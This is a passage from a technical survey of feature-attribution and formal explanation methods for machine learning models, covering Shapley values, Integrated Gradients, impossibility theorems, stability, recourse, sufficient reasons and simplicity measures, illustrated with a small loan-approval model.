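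Another answer is to set every unknown fact to false. The output is then 1 if we know both that her income is high and that she has no debt, and 0 otherwise. This is one of the simple games from the proof, so the two facts get 1/2 each and the guarantor feature gets 0. We could also fill in the unknown facts from some other applicant:

| Treatment of missing features | Reference value | Income | No debt | Guarantor |
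|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over them | 3/8 | 5/12 | 7/24 | −1/12 |
| Set them to false | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Copy the refused applicant (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the approved applicant (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. Shapley's theorem assumes that v is given, so it does not determine which v to use. Versions of the theorem written for machine learning also leave this choice open. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness for models under a closely related list of axioms, but its theorem assumes a given function that turns any list of present and absent features into a complete input.

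### The choice of reference

Each row of the table is the answer to a different question. The third compares the applicant with someone who was refused only because of a debt, a comparison that a refused applicant might ask about. The first compares her with the average applicant, and its score of −1/12 for the missing guarantor is easy to misread. Lacking a guarantor lowers her chances only when we don't know whether she has debts. She has none, so finding a guarantor would not change the decision.

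Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that because so many games are possible, the uniqueness result is meaningless as a reason for choosing any one version. They were especially critical of the conditional version, which averages only over inputs that share the known values and which Chen and colleagues call "observational". Suppose a model outputs y² and ignores x. Nearly all inputs are (x, y) = (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and a very rare one is (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output at (5, 5) is 25. Because x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, learning either value reveals the output, so each feature gets half of the 22.5 difference. That gives x a score of 11.25 even though the model never uses it. The null-player axiom still holds, because x does add something to v, but it will mislead a user who takes it to mean that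 features the model ignores get no credit.

The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression on real data. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They also point out that if every value in the data is unique, which a tiny amount of noise can ensure, any one feature identifies the patient, so all ten features get identical scores.

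Users sometimes want to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as the dispute over being "true to the model" or "true to the data" showed. But they need to know whether their Shapley values are conditional or marginal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) says that the most common implementation of SHAP uses the marginal ("interventional") version. Two analysts who both report "SHAP values" for the same model and input may therefore report different numbers.

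*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, without a reference, scores can't always add up to the output itself. If a model outputs 7 for every input, no feature matters, so every score must be zero, and zeros can't add up to 7. The paper also proves that the sum rule conflicts with a local version of the null-player axiom, which gives a feature zero whenever changing it slightly makes no difference. If a model is constant near the input but has a different output at the reference, every score must be zero, yet the scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs.

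### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted importance scores for neural networks, whose inputs are usually continuous. Their first axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero importance score. One obvious candidate, the gradient, measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, but it violates this axiom. Suppose a credit score equals income up to an income of 1 and stays at 1 above that. For someone with an income of 2, the gradient is zero, even though her credit score is 1 and would be 0 at a reference income of 0.

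Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the credit example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average slope is 1/2 and income gets a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1. The scores satisfy the sum rule whenever the model is smooth enough, because the small changes along the line add up to the total change. They also satisfy linearity, symmetry and the rule that a feature gets zero if the model does not depend on it.

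The second main axiom, implementation invariance, is the consistency condition from the Co-12 list. It requires models with identical outputs to get identical scores. When inputs are yes-or-no, the axiom doesn't guarantee equal scores for two models with the same decision for every possible applicant. We can write the loan model as income × (no debt + guarantor − no debt × guarantor). With a reference of all zeros, Integrated Gradients gives our applicant 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. If we replace income with income squared, no decision changes, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but the scores become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The straight line from the reference to the applicant passes through inputs such as "half a high income", where the two formulas differ, though no applicant could have such an input.

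Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also differ for a model with continuous inputs. An example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full score of 1. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither feature raises the output while the other stays at its reference value. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. For max(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 1) and the same reference, Integrated Gradients is undefined, because the function is not differentiable anywhere on the line.

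The straight line is one of many paths from the reference to the input, and each path gives a scoring method, called a path method. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the original argument for uniqueness, which had two steps. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, the sum rule and the rule about ignored features, and then that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

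*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found that the first claim is false. The claim's proof came from economics, where the function is the cost of a project and the scores are the shares that participants pay. Costs never fall when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall when a feature increases, and its scores can be negative, so the theorem does not carry over. The theorem covers only paths along which no feature reverses direction, but without the restrictions on costs and shares, paths with reversals also satisfy the axioms.

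Such paths can give absurd scores. For the model x₁ × x₂, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature a score of 1/2. A path that first loops from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1), gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores still add up to 1, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

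Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls on the way from the reference to the input. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are averages over paths along which no feature reverses direction. This family includes Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. In 2021, Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples to the second claim too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restored it by also requiring that the scores not depend on a feature's units or zero point, so that switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change them. They also proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies each of several other lists of axioms.

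*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this agreement between different lists favorably but objects that each theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The objection is right about the class, because all the theorems assume a method that compares the input with a given reference. It is too strong about the path, because some of the theorems start from all such methods and the straight-line path follows from the axioms.

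The theorems do not determine which reference to use. The usual choice for photographs is a black image, which gives every black pixel a score of zero because the pixel does not differ from the reference. The scores can therefore miss the pixels that a network used to recognise a blackbird. Haufe and colleagues call axioms of this kind meaningful sanity checks that do not define what a correct explanation is. That seems fair, because the axioms rule out many bad methods, but a method can satisfy them and still not answer the user's question.

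### When scores do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a strong version of this last point. In their setup, a user wants to know how the model's output would change if one feature moved somewhat from its current value, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output. The user sees the importance scores and has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling.

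Two numbers describe how well the user does. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when the model has it, in the worst case over all models that do. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for both, and any other way of guessing blindly also gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem is that for every scoring method that obeys the sum rule and linearity,

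specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no way of reading the scores reliably beats guessing. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is what it would be if its own function were the entire model.

The theorem requires that the feature can take a range of values around its present one, and that the reference gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily meet this last condition.

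The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere. Suppose a model has a single feature, the input is 5 and the reference is 1. Between 4 and 6, model A outputs x, which rises, and model B outputs 10 − x, which falls. Both output 5 at the input. A straight line then extends each model to the reference, where both output 3. By the sum rule, the feature's score is 5 − 3 = 2 in both models, although they respond to a small change in the input in opposite ways. By choosing a different output at the reference, we could give either model any score.

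When there are several features, Bilodeau and colleagues build models that ignore all but one. Linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case. The rising and falling models get exactly the same scores, so the user must give the same verdict on both. Being right more often about one therefore means being wrong more often about the other.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider curves axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable input and reference, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages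 the gradient over noisy copies of the input) were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method was much better than chance on the images.

The experiment on whether to raise or lower a feature is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the testers took a high score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model with the average as the reference, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If earning more would raise the output, someone with a below-average income would still get a negative score for income. Dividing the score by that difference would recover the weight. So the experiment tests a common misreading of the scores as well as the scores themselves. The change of sign below the average may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's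 minimum instead of its average, since no value lies below the minimum. The theorem does not have this weakness because it covers every way of reading the scores.

Several kinds of question can still be answered despite the theorem. If the model is linear, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be used to work out how it responds to any change. For an extremely small change, the gradient is enough to answer the question, though SHAP and Integrated Gradients still may not be. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are also reliable when the question is about the reference itself. If the applicant differs from the reference only in having no debt, the score for "no debt" equals the difference this makes to the model's output.

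The user can also query the model. For models whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a response of a specified size to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach suits narrow questions.

Another way to avoid the theorem is to give up its axioms. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that scores the internal parts of a language model by comparing them with one another. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing the method computes, so the scores do not obey the sum rule, and the paper shows that they are not linear either. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, though this does not show that users can answer their questions with the scores.

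*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses neither axiom. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and is unrelated to the sum rule. Suppose gross and net income carry almost the same information, and two equally good models rely on different ones. A faithful ranking puts gross income first for one model and net income first for the other, so a single ranking for both must be wrong for one model or leave the two features unordered. The result matters most to a bank that retrains its model every month, because an applicant's explanation could change even if the decisions hardly do.

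### Stability

Explanations can also change too much from one input to the next, which is why the Co-12 list includes continuity. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured it by adapting a standard idea from calculus, the Lipschitz constant. Write e(x) for the list of scores at the input x. Their local measure is

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖ over all inputs z within a small distance ε of x

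where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. A large L means that some tiny change in the input causes a large change in the explanation. For data such as yes-or-no answers, where tiny changes make no sense, they take z only from real examples close to x.

By this measure, the popular methods did badly. In one case, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made a change to a photograph of a dog that people could hardly see. The network still classified the dog as a bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the heatmap looked very different. Methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than those that use gradients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola only compare methods with one another and do not propose a threshold for L, because what counts as reasonable depends on the use.

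A low L does not show that a method is faithful, since a method that gives every input the same scores has an L of zero. A high L may reflect instability in the model itself rather than a fault in the method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer looking for bugs should see the model's erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon may need explanations that are steadier than the model.

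The sum rule limits how steady the scores can be. If the reference stays the same, the total of the scores must change by exactly as much as the output does. For a model with p features, the lists of scores at x and z are therefore at least |f(x) − f(z)| / √p apart, so the scores must jump wherever the output does.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022), however, shows that models that are smooth around an input tend to have stable explanations there. Lundstrom and colleagues prove an upper limit on L for Integrated Gradients when the model's gradient changes smoothly. Many neural networks have kinks, so there may be no such limit for them. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad, L is at most the model's steepest gradient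 divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise. More noise makes the scores more stable, but they then describe the model's average behaviour over a wider area.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) weakens the stability requirement. Earlier guarantees depended on heavily smoothing the model, which reduces its accuracy, and were often too conservative to be useful. The paper introduces "soft stability", a probabilistic guarantee that a tester can obtain by sampling for any scoring method. A high probability is enough for most purposes and is easier to check than a guarantee about every possible change.

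### Advice that cannot be continuous

People who receive an unwelcome decision often want recourse, a change they could make to get a better one. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat a list of scores as an arrow showing which features to raise and which to lower. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever some change within the person's reach would help enough, the arrow points towards such a change. The arrow can have any length, and if several directions would work, it can point in any of them. Fokkema and colleagues prove that even with these lenient conditions, for some continuous models, no method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous.

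One of their examples is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. The model's output is x², where x is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. Suppose the user needs to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

Moving right by 2 raises the output by (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4, which is at least 1 only if x ≥ −3/4. By the same calculation, moving left works only if x ≤ 3/4. So the arrow must point left when x is below −3/4 and right when x is above 3/4. In between, either direction works, but the arrow cannot be zero, because an explanation of zero gives no advice. A continuous function that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in between, so no continuous method can give good advice for every picture.

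SmoothGrad, for example, gives the score 2x, which is continuous but is zero at x = 0, where the picture has no contrast and the user most needs help. Counterfactual explanations, which present the nearest input that would get the desired decision, always give recourse when it exists, but they are not continuous. If a model rejects everything inside a circle, someone near the centre should move to the nearest point on the edge, and a tiny step across the centre reverses that advice.

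This result covers every scoring method, including those that break the sum rule, but it concerns only inputs near a point where the right advice changes abruptly. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues can apply at any input. Fokkema and colleagues expect such points in most non-trivial models, since adding a single squared term to a linear model is enough to create them. One exception is a model whose accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Every rejected input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, and the advice changes smoothly.

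Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity to keep recourse. That is surely right, because two similar people who get different advice are not badly off if each person's advice works. Another solution is to list all the options. In the loan model, a refused applicant with high income, a debt and no guarantor could pay off the debt or find a guarantor. An explanation that mentions both does not have to switch abruptly between them for similar applicants.

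Their definition accepts any explanation for people whom no available change would help. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) addresses this with scores designed for recourse, which also identify these people. In one of its tests, they made up 22.2% of the people refused, and any list of important features would have misled them by suggesting that they could change the decision.

A person who can try to change a model's decision may still have no action that is certain to work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) considers people who can change one feature directly and hope that it will affect another. Suppose a loan model uses only savings, and an applicant can change only her working hours. Working more may get her the loan if it raises her savings, but otherwise nothing she can do will help. If the bank does not know whether longer hours would raise her savings, it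 cannot give her advice that is guaranteed to work, however well it understands its own model.

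## Sufficient reasons that guarantee a prediction

A high importance score does not tell an applicant whether the fact it belongs to was enough to get the loan. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that was enough. As long as those facts stay the same, the model's output stays the same, whatever the other facts are. In symbols, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output on an input v if

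f(x) = f(v) for every input x that agrees with v on S

The complete input always satisfies this condition, so the useful reasons are the *minimal* ones, which lose the guarantee if we drop any feature. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called these minimal reasons prime-implicant explanations, after a term from logic. They computed the explanations by turning a probabilistic classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that makes exactly the same decisions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, called them abductive explanations and showed how to find them for any model, including neural networks, that can be written as constraints for an automated solver.

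A minimal reason is not always the shortest one. In an example by Shih and colleagues, a university's model admits a student who has work experience and good grades, passed the entrance exam, and has not applied before. Work experience and good grades are enough to guarantee admission. Work experience, passing the exam and being a first-time applicant are also enough, and this longer reason is minimal too because none of its three facts can be dropped.

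For the loan applicant (1,1,0), the only minimal reason is {income, no debt}. High income alone has a sufficiency score of 0.75, but it does not guarantee the prediction, because a guarantee has to hold for every combination of the other facts. The same requirement rules out "because you are a private-banking client", even though its sufficiency score is perfect, because the model would refuse such a client with a low income.

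### Why, and why not

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the model's output while all the others stay the same.

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | approved | {income, no debt} | {income}, {no debt} |
| (1,1,1) | approved | {income, no debt}, {income, guarantor} | {income}, {no debt, guarantor} |
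| (1,0,0) | refused | {debt, no guarantor} | {debt}, {no guarantor} |

For the applicant (1,1,1), deleting one feature at a time did not show that her lack of debt and her guarantor matter. The contrastive set {no debt, guarantor} shows that they matter jointly.

The last two columns determine each other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that the minimal reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive set, and that the same holds with the roles reversed. Mathematicians call such sets minimal hitting sets. The theorem builds on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

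A sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, we could change the output by changing only the features in some contrastive set, leaving the reason intact, which contradicts the guarantee. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every contrastive set must be sufficient. If it were not, some input would agree with v on the set but get a different output. The features on which that input differs from v would then include a contrastive set that shares no feature with our set, which contradicts the assumption.

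It follows that a feature is in some minimal reason exactly when it is in some contrastive set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. The duality also helps in practice, because one kind of explanation may be much easier to find than the other. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can quickly list all the contrastive sets of a decision tree's output. The same is not true of all the sufficient reasons. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends collecting contrastive examples first and deriving the smallest reason from them.

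Contrastive sets guarantee less than sufficient reasons do. When features have only two values, a contrastive set specifies the change completely. If the bank recorded income in pounds, however, {income} would mean only that some other income would change the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore defines an explanation that guarantees the change. It lists new values for some features and the features that must keep their old values, and the rest may vary freely. The refused applicant (1,0,0) could learn that if she finds a guarantor and keeps her high income, the model will approve her whatever happens to her debts. An ordinary counterfactual explanation gives a single approved input, (1,0,1), so it doesn't tell her whether she would still be approved if she also paid off the debt.

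### What the guarantee costs

To find a minimal reason, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva start from the complete input and try to drop one feature at a time. At each step, a solver searches for an input that has the same values for the remaining features but gets a different output. If no such input exists, the program drops the feature. For the applicant (1,1,1), suppose the program tries to drop income, then no debt, then the guarantor. Income has to stay, "no debt" can be dropped, and the guarantor then has to stay, so the result is {income, guarantor}. If the program tried the guarantor before "no debt", the result would be {income, no debt}. When an applicant receives only one reason, which one it is may therefore depend on the order of the columns in the bank's database.

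The method needs only one search per feature, but each search can be very slow. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard four questions are for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
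| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features alter the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| How many inputs that share these facts get a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Checking a network's sufficient reason has the reverse difficulty, since one counterexample refutes the reason but nobody knows a fast way to rule out all counterexamples. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. They also believe that counting solutions, which #P-complete problems require, is harder than finding one.

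A shortest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear classifier because its features do not interact. A program can rank the features by how strongly each supports the current decision, keep the top k, and check whether the decision holds when the other features take their least favourable values. The same problem is NP-complete for decision trees, although they are a standard example of a readable model.

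Barceló and colleagues suggest calling one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. By this definition, trees and linear classifiers are both more interpretable than neural networks, as most people would expect, but neither is easier than the other on every question. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, networks with 6 layers are also more interpretable than networks with 36, at least for the question about changing k features. These are worst-case results, and a program can need a long time to find a reason that a person understands immediately. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

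In practice, researchers have weakened the guarantee for neural networks by letting each feature vary only within a set distance of its actual value. Even then, according to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), minimal reasons are hard to compute beyond small networks with tens of non-linear units, or inputs with few features. On larger networks, the solver often runs out of time before determining whether a feature can be left out. The usual procedure then keeps that feature to be safe, which makes the reason larger. For one handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 non-linear units, the reason covered a large part of the image.

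De Palma and colleagues instead sort the pixels into three groups: those the solver has proved unnecessary, those for which it has found a change that alters the output, and those it could not decide. This works on networks with hundreds of thousands of units. In images of digits, the pixels proven to affect the output formed a small area that pointed to a recognisable change of shape. But guaranteeing the prediction also requires holding the undecided pixels fixed, so the small area alone is not a sufficient reason.

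*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids slow exact searches by calculating safe bounds on how far the network's outputs can move. The bounds are loose, so the resulting reasons may contain unnecessary pixels, but they are sufficient within the set distance. The method drops many pixels at once, so it has to bound their joint effect, because two features can each be unnecessary while the other is present (like "no debt" and the guarantor for the applicant (1,1,1)). *FAME* gives the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where exact methods are impractical. This is progress, but the network is much smaller than a current language model.

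Methods that need less computation but give no guarantees are unsafe substitutes when someone needs a sufficient reason. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared its guaranteed explanations with those of several heuristic methods and found that the heuristic explanations were not sufficient in most cases.

### Reasons that are too long

Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Republicans from Democrats in the US House of Representatives by 16 key votes. For one Republican they found 30 minimal reasons, and the shortest used 9 of his 16 votes. There were 506 minimal reasons across all the classifier's possible decisions, and none used fewer than 9 votes.

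These reasons are long partly because the guarantee covers inputs that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from census data in which a model predicts that a man has a high income. The only minimal reason consists of his education, his occupation, and the facts that he is married and a husband. It includes "married" because the solver has to check unmarried husbands too. Once we add the rule that husbands are married, we can drop "married" from the reason.

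Ruling out inputs can only shorten reasons, because the guarantee then has fewer cases to cover. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, developed the theory for rules that someone supplies. Yu and colleagues added a way to learn rules from the training data, keeping only those with no exceptions there. Their method also reports which rules an explanation relied on, so people can check them. The rules improve contrastive sets too. Without them, marital status alone was a contrastive set for the man in the example, meaning that he would have got a different prediction if he were unmarried but still a husband, which is impossible.

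Yu and colleagues also found that explanations from SHAP, LIME and Anchors can look much more accurate when impossible inputs are excluded from the evaluation. Some of the errors that formal methods had found in these explanations involved inputs describing people who could not exist.

But background knowledge can bring features the model does not use back into the reasons, which the strict definition had prevented. If the bank adds the rule that every private-banking client has a high income and no debt, then {private-banking client} becomes a minimal sufficient reason, although the model does not use that entry. The explanation is then partly about the bank's customers. An auditor looking for the features a model uses should leave such rules out, or at least check which rules each reason depends on. A rule that holds throughout the training data may also fail for some of next year's applicants,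 and the prediction is then no longer guaranteed for them.

### Guarantees with exceptions

A single strange input can prevent a set of facts from being a sufficient reason, even if the facts guarantee the output in every other case. Requiring a high probability instead of certainty avoids this problem. Shih and colleagues note that Anchors does this, since its rules need only make the same output very likely. They relate it to the *same-decision probability*, the chance that a classifier's decision will stay the same after it receives the remaining facts. For a sufficient reason, this probability is 1. With a threshold of 0.7, "high income" would count as a reason for the applicant (1,1,0).

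The weaker guarantee can be harder to compute. To get the exact probability, we have to count the inputs that receive each output, which is the last question in the table above. For a linear classifier, a program can quickly check an absolute guarantee, but computing the exact probability is #P-complete. Sampling is usually good enough, since 10,000 random inputs give the probability to within about one percentage point. The tester still has to choose which population to sample from, and the probability depends on that choice, as the sufficiency score did.

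Minimality is also harder to guarantee. A sufficient reason remains sufficient when we add facts to it, but adding "no guarantor" to "high income" lowers the probability of approval from 0.75 to 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7. A program that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early. If it tries to drop "high income" first, then "no debt", then "no guarantor", it keeps "no debt" because dropping it would leave high income and no guarantor, with a probability of 0.5. It then drops "no guarantor" and returns {high income, no debt}, although high income alone would have met the threshold.

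### The dispute over irrelevant features

Researchers have also used sufficient reasons as a new standard for judging importance scores. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it is in no minimal reason, and object that its Shapley score can still be nonzero. For the applicant (1,1,0), the guarantor entry is irrelevant in this sense but has a score of −1/12 when unknown facts are averaged over. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there is a model and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

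Conversely, a feature that guarantees the prediction can have a Shapley score of 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ is 1 and −1/2 if x₂ is 0. For the input (1,1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley score is 0, while x₂ gets 1/4. The average output is 3/4 if we know neither feature, 5/4 if we know only x₂, and 1 if we know x₁. Learning x₁ first therefore raises the average by 1/4, and learning it after x₂ lowers the average by 1/4, so x₁'s score is 0. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples with continuous models, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no features.

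Defenders of the scores reply that the two methods may measure different kinds of importance, and the loan model supports this reply. When we average over unknown facts, the value v(S) of a set of facts is the probability of approval given those facts. The Shapley scores summarise how each fact changes this probability on average, whereas sufficient reasons identify only which sets bring it to 1. The score of −1/12 for the missing guarantor is correct as an average of this kind.

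*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that a feature crucial to a prediction can have a score of zero, and that early advocates of the scores had promised a contribution of zero for any feature without influence on the prediction. The axioms guarantee less than that, since the null-player axiom gives zero only to a feature that adds nothing to any group, and no axiom implies that a feature with a score of zero has no influence. The examples therefore refute a common interpretation of the scores but not Shapley's theorem. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading unless the features that receive zero are exactly the irrelevant ones, so their conclusion follows partly from their definition. They have a stronger case when they reject a defence of SHAP based on its popularity and its more than 34,000 citations.

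In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics now attribute the flaws entirely to the choice of v rather than to Shapley's rule itself. They fix the flaws by setting v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. The applicant (1,1,0) then gets 1/2 for income, 1/2 for no debt and 0 for the guarantor. For (1,1,1), the scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the others. Political scientists measure voters' power with the same kind of calculation, using winning coalitions in place of sufficient reasons. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) builds scores from minimal sufficient reasons alone, which excludes Shapley's rule because it also needs the values of other sets.

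The corrected scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features, but they give no credit for making a prediction likely without guaranteeing it. High income alone makes approval 75% likely and having no debt makes it 50% likely, yet each counts for nothing on its own, and the two features end up with equal scores. No fast exact algorithm for the corrected scores is known. Létoffé and colleagues approximate them with a sampling tool called nuSHAP, and for complex models they check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. If the sample is small, a few pixels may look sufficient only because no other image in it has the same values for those pixels.

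Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and close to 0 on handwritten digits, so their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too sweeping. The earlier paper that proved the hitting-set duality had found a strong correlation between SHAP's explanations and contrastive sets. A low overlap shows that a SHAP ranking is an unreliable way to find sufficient reasons, not that SHAP is wrong about average influence.

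## Simplicity and what people can use

An explanation can be exactly right and still too long to use, like the minimal reason that needed nine of a congressman's sixteen votes. To keep explanations short, researchers need a measure of simplicity. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) lists the usual ones for decision trees: the number of features, the number of nodes (questions and outcomes), and the maximum depth, or the largest number of questions the tree asks about one input. For rules, researchers count the conditions in each rule. Description length, which works for any kind of explanation, is the number of symbols or bits needed to write it in a fixed language. Researchers can also restrict explanations to a limited class of functions, such as linear formulas.

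Each measure stands in for something that a person has to do:

| Measure | What it stands in for | Value for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | how many facts to look up | 3 |
| Rule length | how many conditions to check together | 2 ("high income and no debt", "high income and a guarantor") |
| Tree depth | how many steps one applicant can take | 3 |
| Number of nodes | how much to learn to know the whole policy | 7 (3 questions, 4 outcomes) |
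| Description length | how much to read | 5 symbols and a pair of brackets |
| Class of functions | whether the reader knows this kind of formula | a formula of ANDs and ORs |

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network whose output is a weighted sum of learned rules. The rules average only 2.4 conditions, so each is easy to read. But to understand a single prediction, a reader has to inspect about 19 rules on one dataset and only 3 on another.

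A measure of simplicity can also fail to match what people find easy. Suppose a bank asks ten yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with an odd number of yeses. A clerk could apply this policy in seconds, but a decision tree for it needs 1,023 question nodes, because changing any one answer always changes the decision. Conversely, a tree with a single question is useless to someone who doesn't know what the question means.

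Simplifying an explanation can make it less faithful. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) measures this loss by reducing equations for financial decisions step by step to scorecards and finally to tallies, which only count the points in favour. Dropping features with little influence caused almost no loss, and ignoring the sizes of the remaining effects often caused little.

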